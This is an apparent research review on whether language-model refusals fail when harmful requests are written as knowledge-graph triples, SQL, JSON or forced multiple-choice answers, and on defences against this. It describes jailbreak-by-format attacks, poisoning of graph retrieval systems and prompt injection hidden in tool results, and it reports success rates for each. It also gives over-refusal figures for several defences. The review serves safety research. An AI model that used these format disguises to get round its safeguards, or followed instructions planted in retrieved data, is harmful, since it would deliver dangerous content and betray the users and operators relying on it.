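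The effect could be much smaller on graph prompts, because an instruction to explain a graph or turn it into code leaves room for a refusal, unlike a demand for a single letter. He and Wang suggest that a request for code puts a model into a technical problem-solving mode with weaker safeguards. Their scores support this for AMR, but with RDF the code instruction did not raise Claude's or Qwen's average scores. For those two models, either the task in the RDF prompts without that instruction was already enough to weaken refusal, or something other than the task was weakening it.

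Refusal can also form and then disappear. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracked a refusal probe's score through the written reasoning of several open models. In the poorly protected ones, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Removing about 3% of the attention heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of AdvBench requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so it may partly measure harm instead of refusal. Even so, the models seem to have represented something that should have led them to refuse. If the same happens with graphs, a measurement taken only at the end of the prompt would miss the drop.

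### Shallow layers and a single SQL query

He and Wang cite research suggesting that a model's early layers handle wording and grammar while later ones handle meaning. They propose that safety training might mainly affect the early layers, so that a harmful request in an unfamiliar form reaches the later ones without triggering refusal. Their paper doesn't test this explanation.

Measurements of where harm and refusal appear in a model's layers are evidence against the simplest version of the idea. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the probability of a refusal in Llama 3.1 8B builds up gradually between layers 11 and 25. A probe for harm in *NeuroBreak* (2025) was 76% accurate in early layers and up to 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average projection of harmful prompts onto a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32.

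These results show where the signals appear, which may differ from where safety training changed the model. A change in an early layer can have its main effect much later. In *Mood Matters*, for example, the command feature sits in layer 5 of Gemma and affects the refusal signal at layer 15. It is therefore plausible that refusal happens late but depends partly on features of the request's form that the model computes early, which would be a modified version of He and Wang's idea. To test this, researchers could restore the early layers of a safety-trained model to their state before safety training and see whether it still refuses requests written as sentences and as triples.

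Some researchers use "shallow" in another sense. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that earlier work found safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. That finding is about positions in the answer, so it doesn't support a claim about early layers.

Zou and colleagues estimated how much each part of a prompt pushed a model towards starting its answer with "Sure" or "Sorry". In a request written as a sentence, the harmful phrase pushed strongly towards "Sorry". When they wrote the same request as an SQL query, the word "method" and the query's syntax had the most influence, and both pushed towards "Sure".

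The paper illustrates this with a single example, which fits all three explanations. The harmful phrase could lose its influence because the model did not detect the harm, because SQL lacks a trigger for refusal, or because the tendency to complete the query outweighed the tendency to refuse. Testing a harmless query in the same form would at least show how much of the push towards "Sure" comes from SQL itself.

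### The experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test for RDF would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, each written both as a sentence and as triples, with the same instruction. Researchers would train a harm probe only on the sentences, then apply it to the triples and record which requests the model answers. They would need to report the probe's accuracy separately for the answered requests, and measure the refusal signal both at the end of the prompt and during the answer.

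If the probe worked well on the harmful triples that the model answered, a failure to recognise harm would be an unlikely explanation for those answers. Changing the instruction while keeping the triples fixed would then help show whether the model answered because of a competing task or because nothing triggered a refusal. If the probe failed, either the model doesn't represent the harm or it represents it differently in triples.

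Training a second probe on the triples would help tell these apart. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) made a similar comparison in models whose refusal had been weakened by further training on harmless material. The original harm probe kept only 38% of its separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt. A new probe, trained on the changed models, kept 67%, so part of the apparent loss was a change in how the models represented the information. The study also used a control probe that detected whether a request was longer than usual, a property unrelated to harm. The RDF test would need a similar control, along with a classifier that uses only the words in the triples.

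No published study appears to have done this with RDF, AMR or any other knowledge-graph format. Li and colleagues came closest, with their re-encoded text. Harm was still detectable after re-encoding, but it appeared in later layers and less distinctly. Inserting activations from the plain-text version into the model restored refusal. This suggests that changing a request's form can weaken the harm signal without removing it, so a model may register harm only partially. The result may not apply to triples.

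Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B would be good models for the experiment because researchers can inspect the activations of both, and because they responded in nearly opposite ways to the same RDF requests in He and Wang's tests.

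## Graphs and structured data that reach the model through applications

In many applications, the user types an ordinary question, and software adds tables, graphs or the output of other programs before the model receives it. Unlike someone who types a request as triples, this user hasn't written the whole prompt. They may mean no harm, and may never see the added data or know who wrote it.

Refusal matters less here. If someone asks a recipe assistant how hot the oven should be, and the assistant's database contains a false temperature, the model has nothing to refuse. The danger is that it repeats the false figure or follows an instruction someone hid in the data. An application can also restrict the form of an answer so tightly that the model cannot refuse when it should.

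### How retrieval from a knowledge graph works

Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up relevant material and adding it to the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory alone. The material can come from a knowledge graph. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, use a harmless example about the nationality of the director of the film *Kafr Kasem*. A typical system would answer it roughly like this:

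1. A language model reads a collection of documents and extracts triples. From a sentence that calls Borhane Alaouié a Lebanese film director, it might extract (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese).
2. Software joins the triples into a graph and stores it.
3. When the question arrives, the system looks for the relevant part of the graph. Some systems search for triples whose meaning is close to the question's, and others have a language model write a database query.
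4. The system writes the triples it found as text and puts them in the prompt with the question.
5. The model reads them and answers "Lebanese".

El Amrani and Galárraga's own system leaves out the last two steps. It returns the result of a SPARQL query as the answer, along with a record of the triples that produced it, each linked to the exact words in the source document.

Several people can influence what the model receives:

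| Where content enters | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Source documents | Their authors, and anyone who can add or edit documents |
| Extraction of triples | The operator's language model, working from those documents |
| The stored graph | The operator, and anyone with permission to edit it |
| Results from outside tools | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data |
| The question | The user |
| Instructions and the required form of the answer | The application's developer |

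Outsiders can most easily attack these applications through their source documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on a system that answers questions about UK building rules, assumes an attacker who can add a few documents but can't change the model, the server or existing documents. The assumption is realistic for building rules, which come from many sources and change by amendment.

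Errors can also enter without an attacker. El Amrani and Galárraga found a case in which the system correctly answered that a film's director was from India, but the supporting passage described only the film as Indian. They could trace the answer all the way back to source text in 311 of 400 test cases, under favourable conditions, because the model that built the graphs and wrote the queries had access to the expected answers. A trace also shows only where a claim came from, so if somebody plants a false document, the trace will lead to it without showing that it is false.

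### Stereotypes stored as a graph

An early experiment showed that the contents of a graph can shift a model's answers. In *BiasKG*, Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn a collection of social stereotypes into a knowledge graph with 51,371 relations. For each test question, their software retrieved the most closely related triples and presented them to the model as an authoritative source.

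The questions came from BBQ, a standard test of social bias with 58,492 questions. Each describes a situation, asks about the people in it and offers three answers. Luo and colleagues measured how often models chose the biased answer, with and without the graph, and also varied whether the model had to explain its choice:

| Model | With an explanation | Without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.1% → 26.4% | 7.3% → 13.6% |
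| GPT-4 | 1.5% → 7.0% | 1.6% → 8.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% → 59.7% | 48.3% → 46.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9% → 66.0% | 63.2% → 43.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.6% → 61.6% | 61.8% → 57.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, bias increased in all the models, but it fell in three of the five in the runs without an explanation. Refusals may account for part of the fall. The share of unusable answers from Llama 2 7B rose from 5.3% to 34.5% in those runs, and most of the unusable answers that the researchers read looked like refusals. The Llama figures are also unreliable, because another table gives 78.1% instead of 43.4% for what appears to be the same setting. The increases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more convincing, since they appear both with and without an explanation.

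The model's answers changed, but it did not bypass a refusal, because BBQ consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions that the model is supposed to answer. A model could refuse every harmful request written as triples and still be influenced by stereotypes in triples that an application supplied as background.

The experiment doesn't show that the graph format made the stereotypes more persuasive. The comparison runs left out both the triples and the statement that they were authoritative, so either could have caused the change. Luo and colleagues also didn't give the models the same stereotypes in ordinary sentences.

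### Do models believe some formats more than others?

In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of evidence affects how much weight a model gives it. They used 12,000 pairs of conflicting claims, such as two claims about which office a politician holds, each with its own supporting evidence. They either left the evidence as prose or used GPT-4o mini to convert it into tables, knowledge-graph triples or infoboxes (the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages). Ten models then answered each question using two conflicting pieces of evidence in different formats. The researchers excluded questions that a model could already answer from memory and randomised the order of the evidence.

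Only 3% to 24% of answers, depending on the model, acknowledged both of the conflicting claims, compared with 11% to 44% when both pieces of evidence were prose. The models were instructed to answer concisely in both conditions, which probably made them less likely to discuss both sides but doesn't explain the difference. Mixing formats therefore seems to make a model more likely to overlook one of its sources.

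When the ten models chose a side, they picked graphs over tables about 72% of the time on average, and graphs over prose 51% of the time. But these versions didn't always contain the same number of facts, and other tests in the study showed that models prefer evidence with more facts. When Liu and colleagues matched the content, the models picked prose more often than each structured format. They picked tables over prose 40% of the time, graphs over prose 34% and infoboxes over prose 24%.

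With the same content, these models favoured prose about twice as often as a graph, so writing a false claim as triples doesn't by itself make it more believable to them. The amount of detail could reverse this preference, as with Qwen3 8B, which favoured prose over a graph of four triples but favoured a graph of twelve triples over prose.

Liu and colleagues also damaged the brackets, colons and other marks that structure the data. They conclude that models consistently favour well-formed data. Their counts support this for tables and infoboxes, where all ten models favoured the intact version over the most heavily damaged one. For graphs, however, eight of the ten slightly favoured the damaged version. This may be because triples are easier to read without their punctuation than tables are without their dividers.

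Attention weights affect how much each part of the prompt contributes to a model's answer. The researchers adjusted these weights in three of the models so that both pieces of evidence received equal weight. The models then acknowledged both claims more often, but their preferences between formats barely changed. Most of the ten models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger recent models may behave differently.

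### Protecting graph retrieval

An operator can try to keep false material out of the graph, filter what the system retrieves, or check the answer afterwards. *RAG Safety* found in 2025 that existing retrieval methods had no effective way to tell planted triples from genuine ones. He's thesis tested three protections, separately and in every combination, on a graph built from official UK building guidance:

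- a filter that withholds text from any document missing from an approved list
- a check of the graph's claims against a table of values taken from the official text
- a check of whether the cited evidence supports the finished answer

Without protection, planted documents produced the attacker's wrong value for 33 of 150 questions, or for 22 when the attack targeted the graph's relations. Six of the seven combinations of protections brought the attack's success rate below the target that He had set in advance.

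An attack success rate of zero can mean that the system has mostly stopped answering. Every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the questions in the attacked system and lowered accuracy on an untouched system by as much as 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the check never identified a contradiction, only answers it couldn't confirm.

The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main setup, although a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points. The list also had a serious gap, because the software, LightRAG, writes short descriptions of the entities and relations in its graph without recording which document they came from. In a later test, He left a genuine amendment off the approved list. The filter withheld the amendment's own text, but its wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases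 that He could measure. Planted text reached the model the same way. To close the gap, an operator would have to check documents before building the graph, as He recommends, or record a source for every description.

He tested one system with one language model, so the exact rates may not carry over to others. The thesis describes two other recent defences. One uses dates and confidence scores to resolve conflicts between relations before they enter the graph. The other breaks a question into steps and removes relations that look inconsistent at any step. In an earlier study that He cites, labelling sources by credibility cut one attack's success rate from 89% to 46%.

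These checks don't help much if the attacker removes triples, because every remaining triple could be genuine and have a reliable source. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *GraphRAG-LTM* that deleting triples that connect one fact to another made it harder for systems to retrieve the evidence they needed.

### Cleaning a data file field by field

Data can also contain instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an application will pass to a model, such as a web page or a tool result, hoping the model will obey it. The attack exploits the model's training to follow instructions, and the hidden instruction needn't ask for anything the model would normally refuse.

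In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to remove injected instructions from data before it reaches the main model. The filter receives both the user's request and the data so that it can keep instructions that belong there, such as the items on a to-do list the user wants summarized.

Structured data adds a difficulty. Tools often return JSON, and a filter that rewrites a whole JSON file as one piece of text may lose a bracket or a comma and make the file unreadable to other software. DataFilter avoids this in three steps:

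1. Ordinary software parses the JSON into its keys and values, including any nested inside others.
2. The filter model cleans each key and each value separately.
3. The software rebuilds the original structure from the cleaned pieces.

Suppose a recipe tool returns a title, an oven temperature and a comment, and the comment includes an instruction telling the assistant to recommend a particular shop. The filter should remove that instruction but keep the rest of the comment and all three fields. Wang and colleagues suggest that the same approach would work for XML, YAML and HTML, but they evaluated it only on JSON.

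DataFilter was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to complete tasks while some of the tool results contain hidden instructions. The two strongest of four standard attacks succeeded about 42% of the time without a defence, but none of the four succeeded more than 1.2% of the time with DataFilter. When there was no attack, DataFilter reduced the task success rate only from 81.4% to 79.4%. These figures are for the whole defence, so they don't show how much the field-by-field method contributed.

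The protection was much weaker against an attacker who knew about the filter and used a powerful language model to keep improving the hidden instructions. These attacks succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without a defence and 93% with the next-best defence in that test. Some successful attacks disguised the instructions as a necessary step in the user's task.

DataFilter also addresses a narrower problem than the other cases in this section. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it isn't meant to stop a user who writes a harmful request as JSON. Because it looks for instructions, it would probably leave a false oven temperature or a stereotype in place. RDF triples can only state things, so false claims are the more natural risk in a graph, but the text inside a triple could still contain an instruction.

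### Answer forms that leave no room to refuse

Applications often control the output as well as the input. A program that sorts messages or fills in a form may require the model to return one of a few fixed values, and a refusal may not be one of them. Epifantsev and colleagues found that two small models almost never refused questions about hazardous subjects when they had to reply with a single letter. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction on 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

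The study used 300 harmful how-to questions, written in Chinese and translated into English, each with four harmful answer options. Seven versions of the prompt ranged from an open question to a multiple-choice question that also asked for an explanation or a procedure. Judge models based on GPT-4o scored the answers, and people settled disagreements. A reply that gave only a letter didn't count as harmful.

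In Chinese, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.0% of open questions and 31.0% of questions that required it to choose an option and explain the choice. DeepSeek V3.2's rate rose from zero to 72.3%. When only answers with concrete steps or similarly practical information counted as harmful, the average rate in English was 5.0% for open questions and 51.7% for the choice questions. Many models refused more often when the choice questions also asked for a full procedure, perhaps because this made the harm more obvious.

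Adding a fifth option, a refusal to answer, nearly eliminated the problem for most of the models tested. These are the results for the English questions:

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

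The stronger models usually chose the refusal option when it was offered, which suggests that they could recognise the harm but treated the list as the full set of permitted answers. Llama chose it only 2% of the time. A general safety instruction placed before the question also lowered GPT-4o's rate to 1.3%.

Step-by-step reasoning was much less reliable. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on and off and compared its highest rate across the seven prompts. Reasoning lowered that rate from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese, but in English the rate rose slightly, from 98.3% to 99.7%. This comparison used one small model, so stronger reasoning models might do better.

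The reason for the effect is less certain. When Chen and colleagues removed the answer options but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, its rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%, so the options seem to matter. When they replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, the rate of seriously harmful answers fell to 2% or less in the four models tested. They take this as evidence that the multiple-choice task alone doesn't cause the failure. But a model that picks a harmless option has little reason to write anything harmful, so the rate would probably have been low whatever the cause.

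The models in this study could still write a refusal in their own words. An application that accepts only a fixed list of values might reject that refusal as an error, or ask the model to try again. Developers can avoid this by including a value for refusing or for sending the case to a person. A model like Llama 3.1 8B, which seldom used the refusal option, would itself have to change. Chen and colleagues ran a small retraining trial to test that.

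## Training models to refuse across formats

If a model answers harmful requests in a form that its safety training left out, the simplest remedy is to add training examples in that form. When researchers did this for English grammar and multiple-choice questions, it worked but had side effects that would also matter for RDF triples and knowledge graphs, where nobody appears to have tried it. Other methods change how a model represents harm, or how it reasons before answering, in the hope that it will also refuse harmful requests in formats the training examples don't cover.

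### More varied safety examples

Klerings and colleagues found that refusal depends partly on command phrasing, and looked for the cause in training data. They examined the last sentence of each English prompt in the post-training data for the open model families Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. Between 59% and 87% of these sentences were commands, depending on the family and the stage of training.

They then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through pretraining only, and trained it on a tenth of a Tulu 3 dataset. About 1% of the examples concerned safety. One copy of the model got no safety examples, another got them only as commands, and a third got them in a mix of grammatical forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries:

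| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Training on safety examples phrased as commands made the model refuse harmful requests written as commands or statements, but had little effect on those written as conditionals. Training on examples with mixed phrasing made it refuse conditionals too, and scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than three points.

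The paper's introduction describes the result as cutting the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for conditionals. After the retraining, commands had the highest rate, at 23%, up from zero. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the rate for commands rose because spreading the safety examples over several forms left fewer of them as commands, and because the other 99% of the data still consisted largely of commands that the model was learning to carry out. They think a larger training set might shrink the effect.

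Data formats could have the same problem. Post-training often includes many harmless coding tasks, which teach a model to complete whatever query or file it receives. A few refusals written in SQL might not outweigh them. A developer who rewrote some of the existing safety examples as RDF triples, instead of adding new ones, might also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary sentences.

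Balancing only the safety examples may not be enough. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety data had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the training data, yet both models still failed more often on other forms. The retraining experiment used the same kinds of rephrasing for training and testing, so it shows that a model can learn to refuse in the forms it was trained on, but it doesn't test forms missing from the training mix.

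### Harmless examples in the same format

Chen and colleagues ran a small retraining trial on the multiple-choice problem. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B only on harmful questions paired with refusals. The model then began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too, which suggests it had learned to refuse the format.

The model was then trained on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format paired with ordinary answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. With only 60 harmful questions, a result of zero is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 5%. All the test questions used the trained format, so the trial doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmful questions in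 other formats.

The wording of the refusals may also matter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They trained models on either part or both. Llama 3.1 8B helped with 39% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones when trained on both parts, and with 71% when trained on the reasons alone. Its compliance rate on harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than general ones, at 80% against 66%.

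Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. They studied wording, but a data format is an even more obvious cue. If every RDF example in the training data ends in the same apology, a model can fit those examples perfectly by apologising whenever it receives RDF.

Safety examples written as triples should therefore pair each harmful graph with a harmless one that has a similar shape, similar relation names and the same accompanying instruction. The rye-bread graph, with a recipe as its answer, could be one of the harmless examples. RDF makes these examples easy to vary. A developer could shuffle the triples and write each graph in Turtle, N-Triples and JSON-LD without changing its meaning, so that no single layout predicts a refusal.

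Errors in converting requests to RDF could undermine this training. If a parser drops the harmful part of a request but the example still ends in a refusal, the model learns to refuse a harmless graph. Someone would have to check that each graph still contains the harmful request, so RDF examples take more work to produce than rephrased sentences.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change a model's activations, whereas most safety training teaches a model what to write. The method moves the model's activations on harmful material away from those of the original model, until the two are at right angles and the model can no longer continue coherently. It also keeps activations on ordinary material close to the original. If a model represented harm the same way in every format, this could stop harmful answers to requests written as triples without any triples in the training data.

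Klerings and colleagues tested this idea with their eight grammatical forms, on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained with circuit breakers. Harmful requests phrased as commands reliably triggered the circuit breakers, but the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals instead. The models also refused more of the harmless counterparts.

In tests by Chua and colleagues, circuit breakers protected Llama 3.1 8B more than Qwen2.5 7B. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama and from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen. Circuit breakers helped less against the program-based jailbreak CodeAttack, whose success rate fell from 35.0% to 27.7% on Llama and from 41.7% to 39.2% on Qwen.

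Yoosuf and colleagues included a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers in their benchmark, which uses eight structured prompts per request. Some of the prompts combine a format with an encoding. At first these got no harmful answers from the Llama 3 8B models, apparently because the models couldn't understand the combination. With a simpler encoding, at least one of the eight prompts succeeded for 90% or more of the requests, so circuit breakers did not prevent most of the failures once the prompts were readable.

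### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training usually means finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to handle them. Latent adversarial training does not need those prompts. It makes small changes to the model's activations during training, chosen to push the model towards a harmful answer, and teaches it to refuse anyway. Some of these changes may resemble the effect of a format nobody has thought of yet, which is the method's main advantage for requests written as data.

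Yoosuf and colleagues found that, unlike the other Llama 3 8B models on the benchmark, the one trained with this method was surprisingly resilient to the simpler encoding. All the combined prompts had lower success rates against it. They don't report whether the model could follow harmless requests in the same form, so the training may have made it refuse more reliably or made it worse at reading encoded text.

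### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall the relevant safety policy in its written reasoning and apply it before answering. Given a harmful request written as triples, the model would ideally work out what is being requested, recognise that a policy covers it, and refuse. Working out the request may itself help, since requiring models to restate requests in plain text sharply reduced harmful answers in the re-encoding study by Li and colleagues.

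On Yoosuf and colleagues' benchmark, o1 gave harmful answers to 46.5% of the requests with the first combined prompt, which was based on Cypher. The total reached 77.9% after three more prompts, based on SQL, JSON and an invented notation.

o1's results are poor, but probably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude gave harmful answers 57% of the time on average across the eight prompts, so the most successful prompt must have worked at least that often. Yoosuf and colleagues tried that prompt first on o1, and it worked on less than half of the requests. Claude's rate was 100% when they counted a success on any of the eight prompts, but that total isn't comparable with o1's because they tried only four prompts on o1.

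*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests why reasoning alone doesn't prevent such failures. Seven open reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, but still answered many of them. Their training had taught them to restate a problem and then solve it. The researchers added a step between the two where the model judges whether the request is harmful and stops if it is.

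The training used about 1,000 examples, 900 of them harmful. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the average rate of harmful answers over six test sets fell from 82.5% to 3.7%. The model also refused 11% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from none. None of the six test sets focuses on data formats.

The mix of training examples had a large effect on two smaller models. Trained with no harmless examples, both refused about 84% of the harmless look-alikes. With 500, they refused 2% or less but gave harmful answers about 73% of the time. With 100, the 7B model gave harmful answers 14% of the time and refused 32% of the harmless requests. Expanding the training set to 3,000 examples cut those refusals to 2.4% and also slightly reduced harmful answers. An even split worked well in the multiple-choice trial but badly here, so developers can't assume one ratio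 will suit every format.

### Tying the harm signal to refusal

Some jailbreaks leave a model's internal harm signal intact but suppress the signal for refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to make the two rise together. For each harmful prompt, they measure *p*ₕ, the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the harm direction at the end of the user's instruction, and *p*ᵣ, its similarity to the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. The training then reduces this penalty:

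max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

Here *m* is the minimum that both similarities should reach. If *m* were 0.3, a prompt with a harm similarity of 0.4 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.2, because its refusal similarity is 0.2 below the minimum. For harmless prompts, the penalty is max(0, *p*ₕ) + max(0, *p*ᵣ), which discourages either similarity from becoming positive.

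Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model may register harm only once it starts writing. Two further parts of the training teach explicit refusals of harmful requests and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The researchers compared HARC with training on refusals alone, using the same data:

| | Original model | Refusal training | HARC |
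|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four attacks | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CodeAttack only | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of four attacks | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CodeAttack only | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, over-refusal | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC had the lowest average attack success rate of the three and refused fewer harmless requests than the original models. But it lowered the success rate of CodeAttack, the closest of the four attacks to a request written as data, by only six to eight points. Refusal training greatly reduced the average success rate but made CodeAttack more successful on both models.

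CodeAttack prompts produced little harm signal before the training, so the training had little to tie to refusal. Chua and colleagues add that the training had almost no effect on such prompts because their activations are nearly at right angles to both directions. The formula doesn't support this, since a cosine changes fastest at a right angle. More likely, the training lacked suitable examples, and Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when computing the directions.

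Combining HARC with training on pairs of better and worse answers cut CodeAttack's success rate on Llama to 6%, but the over-refusal rate on a second test was 19.5%, compared with 8.1% for HARC alone. On Qwen, the combination lowered CodeAttack's success rate to 19% but nearly doubled the average success rate across all four attacks, from 13.3% to 26.0%. A competing method that also alters activations lowered CodeAttack's success rate on Qwen to 2.5%, but the model then refused every harmless request in both over-refusal tests.

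HARC would probably help with triples if models detect the harm in them but fail to refuse. If triples hide the harm from models, as CodeAttack does, HARC would need training examples that contain triples. HARC also offers little protection for openly available models, because an attacker can undo it by retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples.

### Formats absent from training

Several 2026 studies tested whether safety training carries over to kinds of input it did not include. Their results vary a good deal, and none of the tests described here used RDF or other graph data.

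The most encouraging result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, including computer-optimised strings and human-written jailbreak templates. Adding examples of those attacks to the training raised this only to 96.6%. Both versions refused about 10% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

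*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained tool-using models to follow rules about what they were authorised to do, even when breaking them would earn a higher reward. The training also reduced violations in a version of the task with different documents and tool commands but the same underlying rules. These differences resemble a change of data format more than a new jailbreak template does, although the models were learning to respect limits on a permitted task, not to refuse a harmful one.

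Refusal training can also transfer in only one direction. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that can answer questions about an image or locate things in it. Training on harmful questions barely changed how often the model refused harmful location requests. Training on harmful location requests increased refusal in both tasks, but the model then refused 55% of the harmless questions in one test set. By analogy, refusal training on triples might carry over to sentences better than the reverse, or it might just make a model too cautious.

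In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the general skill of looking past a misleading surface. They trained three models on 72,000 trick questions, most of them unrelated to safety. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where walking would leave the car at home. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, with no jailbreaks in the data. Compared with safety training alone, adding the trick questions lowered the attack success rate by an average of 12 percentage points across nine combinations of model and test set, and raised over-refusal by 0.8 to 2 points.

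Many attacks still worked, with final success rates of 41% to 73% on WildJailbreak, a test set of jailbreaks. The trick questions included 681 related to safety, and Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing those 681.

Their mathematical analysis helps explain when such training should transfer. They treat a change in a prompt's form as a movement of size ρ, at an angle α to the kinds of surface variation covered in training. Under simplifying assumptions, the average resulting change *D* in the model's representation of the prompt has an upper limit:

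*D* ≤ ρ(*A* cos α + *L* sin α)

*A* shrinks as the model gets better at the trick questions, while *L* measures its sensitivity to kinds of variation that training did not cover. When α is zero, only the first term remains, so better training guarantees a more stable representation. When α is 90 degrees, only the second term remains and better training no longer guarantees this, though the model might still refuse because this is only an upper limit. Wang and colleagues did not measure these angles, so nobody knows what the angle would be for a change from sentences to triples.

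Some changes of form may need no special training. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared ordinary requests with versions that used indirect framing, Chinese translation and other changes of language. Average refusal rates stayed between 75% and 82%. Only 6 of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant change in unsafe answers, and most of those changes were improvements. The tests could easily have missed moderate effects. No form was the most dangerous for every model, so developers should choose which formats to cover by testing the model they are training.

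### One format at a time, or training on meaning

The case for covering formats one at a time is that it has been shown to work for the formats covered. In Li and colleagues' re-encoding study, training on plain-text refusals barely helped, while training on refusals in the re-encoded form removed most of the harmful answers. The number of formats in common use is also limited, so a developer could add paired examples in JSON, SQL, Turtle and a dozen others without waiting for a theory of how models represent harm.

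Yoosuf and colleagues argue that training models on individual formats can't keep up, because someone can always find or generate another one. Formats can also be combined with other disguises, so ten formats and ten other kinds of disguise give a hundred pairs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing requests in JSON succeeded 17% of the time on its own and 94% when combined with other changes. Yoosuf and colleagues want models to be trained to respond to the concepts in a request instead of patterns in its text.

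Yoosuf and colleagues' argument is strongest if training a model to refuse requests in one format doesn't help it refuse them in another, but their results suggest that it sometimes helps. Claude refused most prompts in the two invented notations, which its safety data could not have included. This protection weakened when the researchers combined the notations with other disguises, and the attacks' success rates rose from 9% to 48% for one notation and from 23% to 62% for the other.

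Consistency training is a more direct attempt to train on meaning. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models to respond the same way to inputs with the same meaning. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested two versions, one that matches a model's answers across prompts and one that matches its activations. Matching answers protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Neither version needs people to write new refusals, because the model's own response to the plain prompt is the target.

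Applying this to RDF would require deciding which inputs mean the same thing. If triples about a recipe arrive without an instruction, describing the graph may be a good response, and training the model to produce the recipe would teach it to assume that it had been asked for one. Each graph would therefore need an instruction that makes its purpose as clear as the equivalent sentence does.

Training across formats and training on meaning are therefore better used together. HARC's weak result on CodeAttack suggests that a method that targets harm still needs examples in formats where the model doesn't recognise the harm. The grammar experiment suggests that examples in only one form may teach the model little about some others. For now, the best evidence supports paired examples in the common formats, and consistency training could use the same pairs.

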